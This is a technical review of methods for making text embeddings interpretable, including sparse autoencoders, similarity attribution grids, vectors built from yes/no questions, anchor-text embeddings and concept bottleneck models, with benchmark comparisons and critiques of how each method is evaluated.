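The error is small, but the encoding loses the sentences' tense. Unit 4 detects tense in these sentences, with a dot product of 0.4 for A and 1 for B, which are in the past tense, and −0.4 for C, which is in the future. However, TopK removes unit 4 for A and B, and ReLU removes it for C. All three sentences then have units 1 and 2 active, so a list of active units would not distinguish them.

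Raising k would keep more information but make the list longer. A discrete codebook instead replaces the whole vector with the nearest entry in a fixed table of vectors. This leaves only one code to name, but sentences that share a code become indistinguishable.

Shin and Kim trained their autoencoder on vectors that E5, a widely used encoder, produced for 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The autoencoder turns each 1,024-dimensional vector into 12,288 units, of which 32 are active for any sentence. The rebuilt vectors had an explained variance of 0.926, which is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the original vectors from their average.

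The language model GPT-4o-mini named each unit by finding a pattern common to the sentences that activated the unit most strongly. If it found none, it marked the unit as unlabelable. Some units are very specific. One responds to discussions of rhyme schemes, another to the band the Ramones, and another to descriptions of the places a storm hit hardest.

Other units seem to respond to spelling more than meaning. The "Ajax" unit responds to the Dutch football club, a ship called HMS Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War. A unit labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities" responds to software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary. These labels may accurately describe what activates the units, but a reader who saw "Ajax" on a sentence's concept list would not know what the sentence is about.

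### Switching a unit off

If a unit represents a concept that search depends on, switching it off should change the results in a predictable way. Shin and Kim tested this with the query "The record for the longest jump was broken during the Olympic trials". At first, the top five results were all about jumping. When they set the "Jumping Activities" unit to zero, rebuilt the query vector and searched again, the top result was about a world record in the 400 metres and the second was about an American record set at trials. A sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed in fourth place.

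They present four such cases, and in each the search results move away from the concept they removed. Removing a concept goes further than probing for it, because it changes what the search returns. But they did not measure how often the method works over a large set of queries, or whether the new results are more useful.

Switching off the unit may not be the only reason the search results changed in these cases. The search uses the rebuilt vector, which also lacks any information the autoencoder failed to capture. Rebuilding the query without switching off any unit would show how much of the change comes from this loss, but the case studies compare only the original query with the altered one. The original top five results had cosines between 0.8436 and 0.8483, so even a tiny change in the query vector could reorder them. A user could also delete "longest jump" from the query, but the paper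 does not compare the method with rewording.

### Units for words, averaged over a sentence

Tehenan and colleagues decomposed token vectors before the encoder averages them. They ran 20,000 English sentences through three encoders and learned a dictionary of directions, called atoms, a few of which could be combined to rebuild each token's vector. Training also rewarded atoms for predicting each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words.

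The best dictionary for MiniLM, a small encoder, had 64 atoms. One was active mostly for adjectives that modify nouns, such as "technical" and "major", and 92% of its activity was tied to that relation. Another responded to numbers such as "400" and "1500", but only 63% of its activity was tied to one relation. The training rewarded grammatical atoms, so their appearance is weak evidence that the encoder itself organises words this way.

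The paper's more original contribution is a way to measure how much each atom adds to the sentence vector. If s is the sentence vector, dₖ an atom's direction and z̄ₖ its average activity over the words, the atom's contribution is

aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

The formula makes sense because s is approximately the sum of all the z̄ₖdₖ, so the contributions add up to approximately s · s, the squared length of the vector. An atom's contribution can be negative if its direction opposes the sentence vector. Atoms for nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, while those for numbers and adjectives contributed little. If MiniLM is typical, this may be one reason dense encoders give "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" such similar vectors.

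An atom can contribute a lot to a vector's length but have little effect on search. For example, an atom that is equally active in every sentence lengthens all the vectors without helping to tell them apart. Tehenan and colleagues did not test how removing atoms affects similarity scores.

Averaging can also lose information about roles, as it does with fixed word vectors. If "nurse", "doctor", "subject" and "object" each had a separate atom, sentences A and B would have the same averages, because all four atoms would be active once in both. The averaged list would distinguish the sentences only if some atoms stood for combinations, such as "nurse as subject".

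### Reading texts through a language model

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of comparisons. Its toolkit runs each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B, rather than a sentence encoder, and applies an existing sparse autoencoder to the model's internal vectors. The autoencoder has 65,536 units, 61,521 of them labeled. The toolkit takes each unit's highest activation on any token, so one vector records thousands of possible properties of the text.

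The method can therefore annotate documents written by a person or any other model. But its units come from Llama, so they do not explain how a separate search encoder processes the same documents.

In one test, the researchers compared the autoencoder with two other methods of finding differences between the answers of several chatbots. Those two had a language model read the answers directly, then summarised or clustered its findings. Each method proposed up to ten differences, and a language model then checked how often each one occurred. The table gives the number of tokens each method processed, in millions.

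| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Language model with summaries | Language model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several recent chatbots against one another | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a special prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest with many chatbots because the program can compute each answer's units once and reuse them. But token counts are only a rough guide to price, because most of the autoencoder's tokens go through Llama 70B in the first and third comparisons, while the other methods mainly use Gemini 2.5 Flash.

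The differences the autoencoder proposed were larger on average, and in comparisons of many chatbots, more of them held up when checked. In comparisons of only two sets of answers, its proposals covered about as many answers as the other methods' or slightly fewer. The clustering method also found one of the autoencoder's biggest differences, that Grok-4 offered further help more often than the next chatbot. The gap was 46.3 percentage points with the autoencoder and 46.1 with clustering.

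The units seem useful for finding texts by how they are written. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary dense encoder returned a text about repetitive loops, while the autoencoder returned one that kept repeating the same French words. Over six collections of 10,000 texts, the autoencoder generally matched or beat the other search methods on queries of this kind. It did best on material similar to its training data, and combining it with the strongest dense method gave better results than either alone.

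Jiang and colleagues also used it to debug the language model Tulu-3. In the model's training data, they noticed that units for mathematics and lists in the questions tended to appear with a unit for hope in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which followed many mathematics problems. They then wrote new questions and found that Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase, sometimes after programming questions too. This confirmed their suspicion without relying on the units' labels.

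### Testing the units and their labels

Shin and Kim cite high explained variance and nearly perpendicular directions as evidence that their units separate the concepts in a vector, but both measures are weaker evidence than they seem.

The average absolute cosine between two of the learned units is 0.041. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the average is about √(2/(π × 1,024)), or 0.025. Random directions, which don't represent anything, would therefore pass this test more easily than the learned units.

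An autoencoder with an explained variance of 0.926 could still lose a concept completely, because it leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained. In the earlier example of a perfectly readable tense direction, past-tense vectors had a reading of 0.1 and present-tense vectors −0.1. With equal numbers of each, tense accounts for a variance of 0.01. Vectors of length 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so tense could make up as little as 1% of the total, which is less than the unexplained 7.4%.

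Shin and Kim say that they did not search for the best settings, so a better autoencoder might leave less out. Tripling the number of units from 4,096 raised the explained variance by only about one percentage point, from 0.914. Allowing more than 32 active units should help more, but people would then have a longer list to read for each sentence.

These figures also show how arbitrary the list of units is. Autoencoders with 4,096, 8,192 and 12,288 units rebuild the vectors almost equally well, so explained variance gives little reason to prefer one list of supposed concepts to another. Shin and Kim do not report a direct test of stability, such as training the same autoencoder several times from different random starting points and counting how many units reappear. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the units an autoencoder learns depend on its training data.

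The units also differ greatly in how often they are active. In Shin and Kim's autoencoder, the median unit is active for about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million. If 32 units are active for each sentence, each unit is active for about 10,000 sentences on average. A small minority of units must therefore be active very often and contribute most to rebuilding the vectors. Many of the published examples are narrow concepts, such as the Ramones, which are of little help in interpreting a typical sentence's vector.

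A stable unit can still have an inaccurate label. A label based only on the sentences that activate a unit most strongly may not fit the weaker cases. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the labelling model ten random examples that activate the unit and ten that do not. They still had to relabel many units before using them, and they warn the model that summarises the findings that some descriptions are inaccurate. Tehenan and colleagues describe their best atom inconsistently, tying it to adjectives such as "technical" in their list of atoms but to adverbs in their discussion.

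Jiang and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a unit for a general concept stays off in some cases because a more specific unit covers them. For instance, a "medical staff" unit might be active for "doctor" but not for "nurse", because "nurse" has its own unit. Someone using the general unit to search for texts would unknowingly miss those about nurses. They cite another case in which a unit seemed to distinguish human writing from AI writing, but mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation.

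Simple alternatives sometimes do as well as an autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues created pairs of text collections with a known difference, such as film genre or tone, and had GPT-5 rate from 0 to 1 how closely each method's description matched that difference. The autoencoder's top five units averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.80 for tone. When GPT-5 read the two collections and described the main difference in a sentence, it scored 0.90 for genre and 0.78 for tone.

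Defenders can reply that the units don't need to be unique or perfectly labelled to be useful. Jiang and colleagues use them as leads, relabel the ones that matter and check each finding against the texts. This reply works well for data analysis, where a wrong label only wastes some time on checking. It works less well for explaining an encoder's output. Checking that a sentence mentions jumping confirms the label for that sentence, but doesn't show that the encoder used jumping to rank it. Showing that would take more experiments like Shin and Kim's, with controls.

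### Tracing a similarity score to pairs of words

Other researchers divide a similarity score among the words of the two sentences instead of naming units. Because the score depends on both sentences, the importance of a word such as "nurse" depends on the words in the other sentence. Opitz and colleagues explain that these methods therefore produce a grid with one value for each pair of tokens.

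For an encoder that averages its token vectors, one such grid follows directly from the arithmetic. If the first sentence has n token vectors xᵢ and the second has m token vectors yⱼ, the dot product of the averages is

u · v = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ

Each pair of tokens contributes exactly its dot product divided by nm, but the encoder's layers have already mixed information from the whole sentence into each token's vector. For example, the vector for "nurse" may carry information about "thanked", so a high value for the pair "nurse" and "nurse" doesn't show that the word itself produced it.

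Integrated Jacobians trace the score further back. The method compares each sentence a with an uninformative reference input r. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a network changes when each input changes slightly. The method averages the Jacobian over many points on the straight line from r to a, which gives a matrix J_a that accounts for the whole change in the encoder's output e:

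e(a) − e(r) = J_a (a − r)

The same holds for the second sentence, b. If the reference input's own vector is zero, multiplying the two results gives the similarity as a dot product:

e(a) · e(b) = (a − r)ᵀ J_aᵀ J_b (b − r)

The right-hand side is a sum with one term for every pair of input entries, and adding up the terms for each pair of tokens produces the grid. For example, if an encoder has one input and one output, with e(x) = x², r = 0, a = 3 and b = 2, its average slopes are 3 between 0 and a, and 2 between 0 and b. The formula gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36, which equals e(3) × e(2) = 9 × 4.

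A computer has to approximate the average with a limited number of points. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, the grid for two sentences with a similarity of 0.618 was off by only 0.001 with 50 points. This exact version requires fine-tuning the encoder first, so it explains a slightly different model, but an approximate version works on existing encoders. A related method, BiLRP, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer.

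Tehenan and colleagues object that these methods need a lot of computation. They add that tracing a score all the way back to the input is impractical, so researchers have to pick an intermediate layer more or less arbitrarily. At that layer, the tokens' vectors already contain some information from their neighbours, which brings back part of the problem the methods were meant to solve.

Attribution has one clear advantage over S3BERT and sparse autoencoders, because the grid can account for the whole score without an unnamed remainder. A correct total doesn't prove that every cell is right, though, since many different grids have the same total and the result depends on the reference input. The grid also contains only words. For sentences A and C, it might show that "thanked" and "thank" contributed a lot, but the reader would have to work out that they differ in tense. For A and B, high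 values for "nurse" with "nurse" and "doctor" with "doctor" would explain the high score, but the grid wouldn't show that the two had changed places.

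## Benchmark comparisons of vectors built from yes/no questions

In a question-based embedding, each entry of a text's vector is the answer to a yes/no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Researchers therefore know what each entry stands for from the start, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they find the units first and name them afterwards. A full question is harder to misread than a label such as "Ajax", although the answer can still be wrong. Because the answers form an ordinary vector, researchers can run them through the same benchmarks as a dense encoder and measure how much accuracy the readable version loses.

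In 2023 McInerney and colleagues built CHiLL, an early system of this kind for clinical notes. Experts wrote the questions, a language model answered them from each patient's records, and the answers became features for classifying patients. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that expert questions are expensive and hard to reuse for other kinds of text. Later systems have language models write the questions too.

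### Predicting brain scans from 29 answers

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested how well their method, QA-Emb, could predict brain activity from the words of a story. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while a scanner measured activity in about 100,000 small regions of each brain.

GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. One prompt told it to use what it knew about neuroscience, and another gave it sentences from the stories. Two smaller language models then answered every question about each run of ten words, and the researchers averaged their answers. Finally, a regression learned a weight for each question, so that the predicted activity is a weighted sum of the answers:

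predicted activity = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ₆₇₄a₆₇₄

Here a₁ is the answer to the first question and θ₁ is its weight. To shorten the list, the researchers used a regression that penalises large weights. This pushes the weights of redundant or unhelpful questions to zero, and the program drops those questions.

The main baseline was an older readable vector with 985 features, each recording how often words occur with one particular word. With the full set of questions, QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% better than the baseline, 5% better than vectors from BERT and 7% worse than the best vectors from the LLaMA language models. In another comparison in the same paper, QA-Emb averaged 0.114 and the baseline 0.097, a difference of about 18%.

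For one of the three people, the shortened list of 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 baseline features. The margin is tiny, but a person can read all 29 questions in a minute. They include "Does the sentence include dialogue?" and "Is time mentioned in the input?" The weights were also partly consistent with earlier neuroscience, since the question about physical settings had high weights in brain areas already known to respond to places.

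Even a list of only 29 questions can be misleading if some of the questions overlap. Two of them are "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and the same question with "reference" instead of "mention". They ranked last in importance, with scores of 0.547 and 0.545. The regression probably split one concept's weight between them, so anyone looking at only one of them would underestimate how much places matter.

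QA-Emb also had an advantage over a general-purpose encoder because its questions were selected using the scans. Short lists seem to work best when they are designed for a known purpose. In a smaller experiment, Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions, 25 for each of four collections of texts, and then pick the ones relevant to each collection. Keeping only those questions, about 26 per collection, doubled the average score for how well the vectors separated the categories, from 0.095 to 0.191.

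### Questions that separate similar texts

Sun and colleagues wanted one list of questions for every purpose. They observe that a language model given only example texts tends to write generic questions, many of which are answered yes for many texts. Their system, CQG-MBQA, instead has the model write questions that distinguish a group of texts from similar groups.

The program encodes 6.8 million texts with AnglE, a dense encoder, and sorts the vectors into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, it picks six texts from the cluster, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini then writes ten questions whose answer should be yes for the six texts and no for the other 36.

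Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with animals. Suppose the cluster contains whales and dolphins, and the other clusters contain sharks, giraffes and eagles. Sharks also get a yes to "Does it live in water?", and giraffes to "Is it a mammal?" Asking whether the animal hunts by echolocation separates whales and dolphins from the other animals, and the question would still be useful for a text about bats.

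GPT-4o-mini sometimes writes questions that don't separate the texts, so the program tests each one on ten more texts, five from the question's own cluster and five from other clusters:

quality = (yes answers inside the cluster / 5) − (yes answers outside it / 5)

A question that gets a yes for four of the five texts inside the cluster and one of the five outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a question that gets a yes for all ten scores 0. This is a rough filter because, with so few texts, the score can only change in steps of 0.2. The program keeps at most four questions per cluster and removes any question whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the vector of a question it has already kept. This leaves 9,614 questions.

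Sun and colleagues estimate that using a language model to answer 10,000 yes/no questions about the texts in MS MARCO, a search collection of about 8.8 million texts, would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and almost $7.3 million with GPT-4o. They therefore train a small classifier for each question. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for only 1,000 texts, which costs about $31 for all the questions, and the classifiers learn to predict these answers from AnglE's vectors. To process a new text, the program runs AnglE once and gives the resulting vector to all the classifiers. Renting a graphics card for 126 hours adds about $10, bringing the total to about $41.

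### Scores on standard benchmarks

Sun and colleagues compared CQG-MBQA with other representations on similarity, search and clustering tasks, using seven collections of texts for each. The similarity score is the rank correlation between a system's cosines and people's ratings. The search score is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The clustering score measures how well automatically formed groups match known categories. The table shows the average scores, which have a maximum of 100.

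| Representation | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 56.22 | 23.95 | 10.61 |
| BM25 word matching | not tested | 47.97 | not tested |
| QA-Emb's questions, answered by classifiers | 65.20 | 17.03 | 29.02 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.60 | 30.30 | 35.48 |
| A small Sentence-BERT encoder | 80.02 | 51.50 | 38.87 |
| AnglE | 85.93 | 60.00 | 42.11 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 82.31 | 62.14 | 43.07 |

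For the QA-Emb row, Sun and colleagues tested only that method's way of writing questions. They adapted one of its prompts to produce 10,654 general questions, then answered them with their own kind of classifier. The original method, which has a language model read each text to answer the questions, might do better.

AnglE is the most useful comparison, because CQG-MBQA's classifiers take only AnglE's vectors as input. Turning those vectors into yes/no answers lowered scores by 8.3 points on similarity, 6.6 on clustering, and 29.7 on search, where the drop was about half of AnglE's score.

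Search probably suffers most because it often depends on particular names. Someone looking for studies of one drug gets little help from a question about whether a text concerns medicine, since thousands of documents get the same answer. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical searches, CQG-MBQA scored 9.7, while plain word counts scored 21.5 and BM25 scored 32.1. BM25 is a much older method and is also readable, since every match is a word that the query and the document share.

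Yes/no questions may work better when combined with BM25, a keyword-based ranking method. Benara and colleagues tested 2,000 yes/no questions on a small search benchmark with 5,210 documents. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The questions alone scored 0.45, BM25 alone scored 0.77, and the combination scored 0.80.

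All the dense models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) added a newer encoder based on ModernBERT, which scored 85.07 on similarity and 41.55 on clustering, slightly below AnglE on both. Neither comparison includes encoders from 2026, so the gap between CQG-MBQA and the best current models could be larger than these figures show.

### Reading 449 answers

Sun and colleagues also tried to measure how easy the vectors are to interpret. Their measure, "cognitive load", is the number of questions that are answered yes for both texts being compared. For vectors of ones and zeros, this equals the dot product.

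Five made-up questions about the nurse and the doctor show how it works:

| Question | A: "The nurse thanked the doctor." | B: "The doctor thanked the nurse." | C: "The nurse will thank the doctor." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text about health care? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does somebody thank somebody else? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has the event already happened? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does the nurse give the thanks? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
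| Is the text about sport? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B share three yes answers, as do A and C, so each pair has a cognitive load of 3. Both pairs have a cosine of 3 / (√4 × √3), or about 0.87. Like the toy dense vectors, these vectors give the same score to a change of roles and a change of tense. A reader can now tell the two changes apart by looking at the answer that differs, but cognitive load doesn't count that answer.

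On the similarity collections, the average load was 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for QA-Emb's questions and 6 for word counts. CQG-MBQA's contrastive questions cut the load by about two-thirds, but 449 answers are still too many to read to explain one similarity score. At ten words per question and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 18 minutes.

There is also no obvious way to pick out the important questions. Each shared yes adds exactly 1 to the dot product, even if the question would get a yes for almost any text. Sun and colleagues show nine of the 9,614 questions in an example that uses the titles of two medical studies about cocoa and dark chocolate. One of the nine is whether the article is "intended for educational purposes", and it counts as much towards the score as a question about a disease.

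Using fewer questions lowers the load a lot. Sun and colleagues found that similarity scores stop improving at about 3,000 questions. Wang and colleagues estimate from Sun's graphs that a list of 1,000 questions would have a load of 43 and a similarity score of 75.24, only 2.4 points below the full list. Raising the threshold, so that a classifier must be more confident before it answers yes, also lowers the load, but it lowers the benchmark scores too.

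Cognitive load measures how long an explanation is, not whether anyone understands it. A vector in which every answer was no would have a load of zero, the best possible result, but would explain nothing. Sun and colleagues did not test the measure on readers.

### How often the answers are right

CQG-MBQA's cosine similarity depends only on the yes/no answers, so the list of answers fully accounts for each score. This is a clear advantage over S3BERT, whose unnamed residual block largely determined its similarity scores. But readers also need the answers to be correct, and good benchmark scores don't show that the answers are correct.

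Shuffling which question belongs to which entry would leave every benchmark score unchanged, as with Simhi and Markovitch's randomly named dimensions. Even meaningless questions could do well. For example, a program could choose thousands of random directions and record a yes whenever a text's vector had a positive dot product with one of them. Two vectors 60 degrees apart would get the same answer for about two-thirds of the directions, and two vectors 90 degrees apart for about half. The share of matching answers would closely track the angle between the vectors, so it would rank pairs of texts much as AnglE does.

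Sun and colleagues did not run that comparison, but their results show that the choice of questions matters. With the same encoder, QA-Emb's questions scored 12.4 points lower on similarity than the contrastive questions. This is evidence that the contrastive questions divide texts in more useful ways, but not that each division matches the wording of its question.

More direct evidence comes from comparing the classifiers' answers with GPT-4o-mini's on texts held out from training. They agreed 96% of the time, which sounds excellent, but only 112,645 of the 958,734 reference answers were yes. A program that always answered no would have agreed 88% of the time. An appendix gives separate figures for the yes answers:

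| Measure for yes answers | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.97 | The classifiers found 97% of GPT-4o-mini's yes answers |
| Precision | 0.74 | GPT-4o-mini agreed with 74% of the classifiers' yes answers |
| F1 | 0.84 | The two combined, by the same formula as Smatch |

About 26% of the classifiers' yes answers were wrong by GPT-4o-mini's standard, and the yes answers are the ones a reader sees. A shared yes correctly explains a similarity score only if it is right for both texts. If the mistakes were independent, only about 55% (0.74 × 0.74) of the shared yes answers would be right for both. Similar texts probably produce similar mistakes, which would bring the figure closer to 74%.

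The classifiers also wrongly answered yes to about 4% of the questions whose answer was no. At that rate, a single text would get almost 400 wrong yes answers across the 9,614 questions. The true number may be smaller, because half of the test texts for each question came from the question's own cluster and another 30% from neighbouring clusters, where mistakes are easier to make. But correct yes answers should also be rarer in ordinary texts, so precision on ordinary texts could be higher or lower than 74%.

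These classifiers are essentially probes and share their weaknesses. A classifier may rely on something that merely tends to accompany the property in its question, as a tense probe can rely on verbs other than the main one. It also can't recover anything the encoder didn't record. If AnglE gave sentences A and B nearly the same vector, a classifier for "Does the nurse give the thanks?" would probably give both the same answer.

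A language model that reads the text avoids the second problem but still makes errors. Benara and colleagues tested four language models on 54 sets of texts, each with one yes/no question and known answers. The models were fairly accurate on average, but did little better than chance at deciding whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from fields such as chemistry and also contained numbers and mathematical notation.

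They also replaced their language models with a single smaller network that answers all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the language models' answers only 88.5% of the time, yet the average correlation with the brain scans fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines so many answers that individual mistakes have little effect, so a good overall score is weak evidence that any one answer is correct.

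### Replacing specific questions with general ones

A reader might prefer a summary to hundreds of detailed answers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) organises the questions in four levels, from general to specific. The program sorts the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, splits each into five, and repeats the split twice more. GPT-4o-mini writes contrastive questions for the clusters at every level, so smaller clusters produce more specific questions.

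The program then gives each specific question a more general "parent" from the level above. It turns the questions into statements and uses another network to estimate how likely one statement is to follow from another. For example, "The text is about nurses" implies "The text is about health care", but not the reverse. The parent is the question in the larger cluster that is most likely to follow from the specific one.

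When two texts share many yes answers, a reader sees only the more general parent questions, each listed once. In a published example about blood pressure, two general questions replace four specific ones. This shortens the list most for the most specific questions and for low thresholds, which produce the most yes answers.

This summary doesn't affect benchmark scores, because the program still computes the cosine from the specific answers. The reader sees a shorter list than the one that produced the score. If a parent question doesn't fit, the explanation is wrong even when the original answers were right. In the blood pressure example, a question about whether the information concerns health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text about depression could get a yes for the first question and a no for the second.

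Oda and colleagues checked whether the specific questions imply their parent questions. For many pairs of levels, the network rated this as more likely than not for over 67% of the questions, so up to a third may not fit. The check also overstates the fit, because the same network chose the parent questions. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that they inspected only a sample of the questions and that a fuller human evaluation is needed.

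Each level can also serve as a separate question list. The table gives average scores at a threshold of 0.5. The search figures cover six of the seven collections that Sun and colleagues used. The last row shows a new run of CQG-MBQA that kept more questions.

| Question list | Number of questions | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 16.71 | 32.61 |
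| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 27.29 | 36.93 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 31.62 | 38.04 |
| CQG-MBQA, new run | 16,419 | 79.28 | 30.93 | 38.16 |

Using more questions improves the scores but increases the cognitive load. Oda and colleagues recommend level 3 as the best balance, because the load rises steeply from level 3 to level 4 while the scores improve only slightly. This is convincing for similarity, where going from level 4 to level 3 removes three-quarters of the questions and lowers the score by half a point. It is less convincing for search, where the same cut lowers the score by 4.3 points, or about 14%. At level 2, the search score is about half what it is at level 4.

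General questions are easier to read, and they sometimes perform better too. Oda and colleagues compared lists of equal length by randomly sampling questions from the more specific levels. With a strict threshold of 0.7, general questions tended to do better, especially in short lists. A specific question gets a no for nearly every text, so a short list of them leaves most texts with almost no yes answers. With a threshold of 0.3, how general the questions were made little difference.

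Benchmark scores were highest with a threshold of about 0.3, but at that setting a classifier outputs yes even when it assigns yes only a 31% probability of being correct. Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with the answers if the threshold is too low, as it may be at 0.3.

### Comparing texts with other texts

Wang and colleagues' method, LDIR, uses 200 to 500 example texts, called anchors, instead of questions. It works like the comparison with Wikipedia category names, with anchors in place of the names. Each entry is the cosine between the new text's vector and one anchor's vector. To choose anchors that differ from one another, the program repeatedly adds the text whose vector is farthest from those already chosen.

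With AnglE as the encoder and 500 anchors, LDIR averaged 82.82 on similarity, compared with 77.60 for CQG-MBQA. On the six search collections it scored 46.68, ahead of CQG-MBQA (29.97) and BM25 (43.23), and on clustering it scored 38.67. LDIR keeps much more of AnglE's accuracy than CQG-MBQA does, with about a twentieth as many entries. This may be partly because each entry is a number such as 0.76, which can carry more information than a yes or a no.

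Wang and colleagues rate LDIR's interpretability as medium, since similarity to a text is less explicit than an answer to a question. Its cognitive load is hard to compare with that of the other methods because the measure works only on vectors of ones and zeros. When they set the 25 highest entries to one and the rest to zero, the load fell to 14, but the similarity score dropped too, to 75.87, which is below CQG-MBQA's. Each of those 14 items is also a whole text that the reader must interpret, rather than a single question.

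Another version used four encoders, trained for grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference, to make the entries more specific about how two texts are alike. It averaged 61.39 on three of the similarity collections, well below the 74.44 for CQG-MBQA.

### Questions from a medical catalogue

A specialised field may already have a list of concepts that experts agree on. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Unified Medical Language System, which gives synonymous medical terms the same identifier. *QIME* sorts five million passages of medical literature into 2,500 clusters and looks up the medical terms in each. A language model then writes contrastive questions, guided by the names and descriptions of the matching concepts. After filtering, 8,855 questions remain.

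In one version of QIME, classifiers answer the questions as in CQG-MBQA. Another version needs no training. It encodes the text and all the questions with MedEmbed, a dense medical encoder, and marks the 256 questions most similar to the text as yes. To avoid near-duplicates, a refinement lowers a question's score if it resembles one already chosen:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the text − 0.3 × highest similarity to a chosen question

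Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.70 to the text and 0.90 to a question already chosen. It scores 0.49 − 0.27 = 0.22. A second question, with similarities of 0.65 and 0.50, scores 0.455 − 0.15 = 0.305, so the program picks the second question even though it is less similar to the text.

The table compares these methods on biomedical texts. It includes EmbeddingGemma, a general-purpose dense encoder from 2025.

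| Method | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 54.97 | 26.40 | 41.07 |
| LDIR with 500 anchors | 79.30 | 39.13 | 40.05 |
| QIME with classifiers | 61.88 | 32.15 | 43.61 |
| QIME without training, avoiding duplicates | 79.66 | 41.10 | 44.90 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 80.46 | 40.40 | 42.94 |
| MedEmbed | 86.99 | 49.37 | 44.58 |

Medical questions clearly help on medical texts. The training-free version roughly matches EmbeddingGemma, and it scores slightly higher than MedEmbed on clustering but much lower on search. The similarity scores are the least reliable because they come from only 100 sentence pairs.

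However, the training-free version selects questions that resemble the text instead of answering them, so it can mark a question as yes when the correct answer is no. For example, if a note reports that a scan found no blocked artery, "Does the patient have a blocked artery?" would probably rank high, especially since some dense encoders represent negation poorly. The program also marks exactly 256 questions as yes for every text, even a five-word sentence to which most of them are irrelevant.

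Tang and colleagues show the highest-ranked items from three methods for a note about a patient with a history of lung cancer. The patient had chest pain, and a scan ruled out a blocked artery but showed that the cancer had spread. CQG-MBQA's top question is whether the text discusses medical conditions or treatments. The answer is correct but hardly informative, as is the answer to the next question, "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" One of LDIR's three closest anchors is a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer. QIME's questions are much more specific, but its top question is "Is there a focus on pain control in terminally ill or cancer patients?", and the note does not mention pain control.

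## Intervention experiments on models that compute through named concepts

If a model calculates its output from a concept list, a researcher can change one entry and check whether the output changes as the entry's name suggests. Such models contain a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concept scores. One network computes these scores from the input, and a second, usually much simpler, computes the output from the scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 for classifying images.

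### Changing one score

Suppose a hospital program sorts messages into "done" and "to do". It gives each message three concept scores between 0 and 1 and calculates

output = 2 × past tense − 3 × request − 1 × deadline − 0.5

A message counts as "done" if the output is above zero. Sentence A, "The nurse thanked the doctor", might score 0.9 for past tense and 0 for the other two concepts. Its output is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the program files it under "done". If a researcher changes only the past-tense score, setting it to 0, the output becomes −0.5 and the program files the message under "to do".

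The same edit does not change the prediction for "The nurse asked the doctor to call back". With scores of 0.9 for past tense and 0.8 for request, the model's output is 1.8 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −1.1, which means "to do". Setting the past-tense score to 0 lowers the output to −2.9, while setting the request score to 0 raises it to 1.3 and flips the prediction. The past-tense label is correct for both messages, but the edits show that it decides the prediction for only one of them, which a reader could not have learned from the labels alone.

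Editing scores cannot show whether a concept's name is accurate, though. In a linear bottleneck, a researcher can calculate from the weights that lowering the past-tense score from 0.9 to 0 will lower the output by 1.8. The output would fall by the same amount if the score actually responded to the absence of the word "will". To test the name, the researcher has to edit the text, for example by changing "thanked" to "thanks", and check that the past-tense score falls while the other scores stay about the same.

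### Text Bottleneck Models

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) applied the concept bottleneck design to text in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Their Text Bottleneck Model needs no human-written concepts, because GPT-4 generates the concepts and also scores each text on them.

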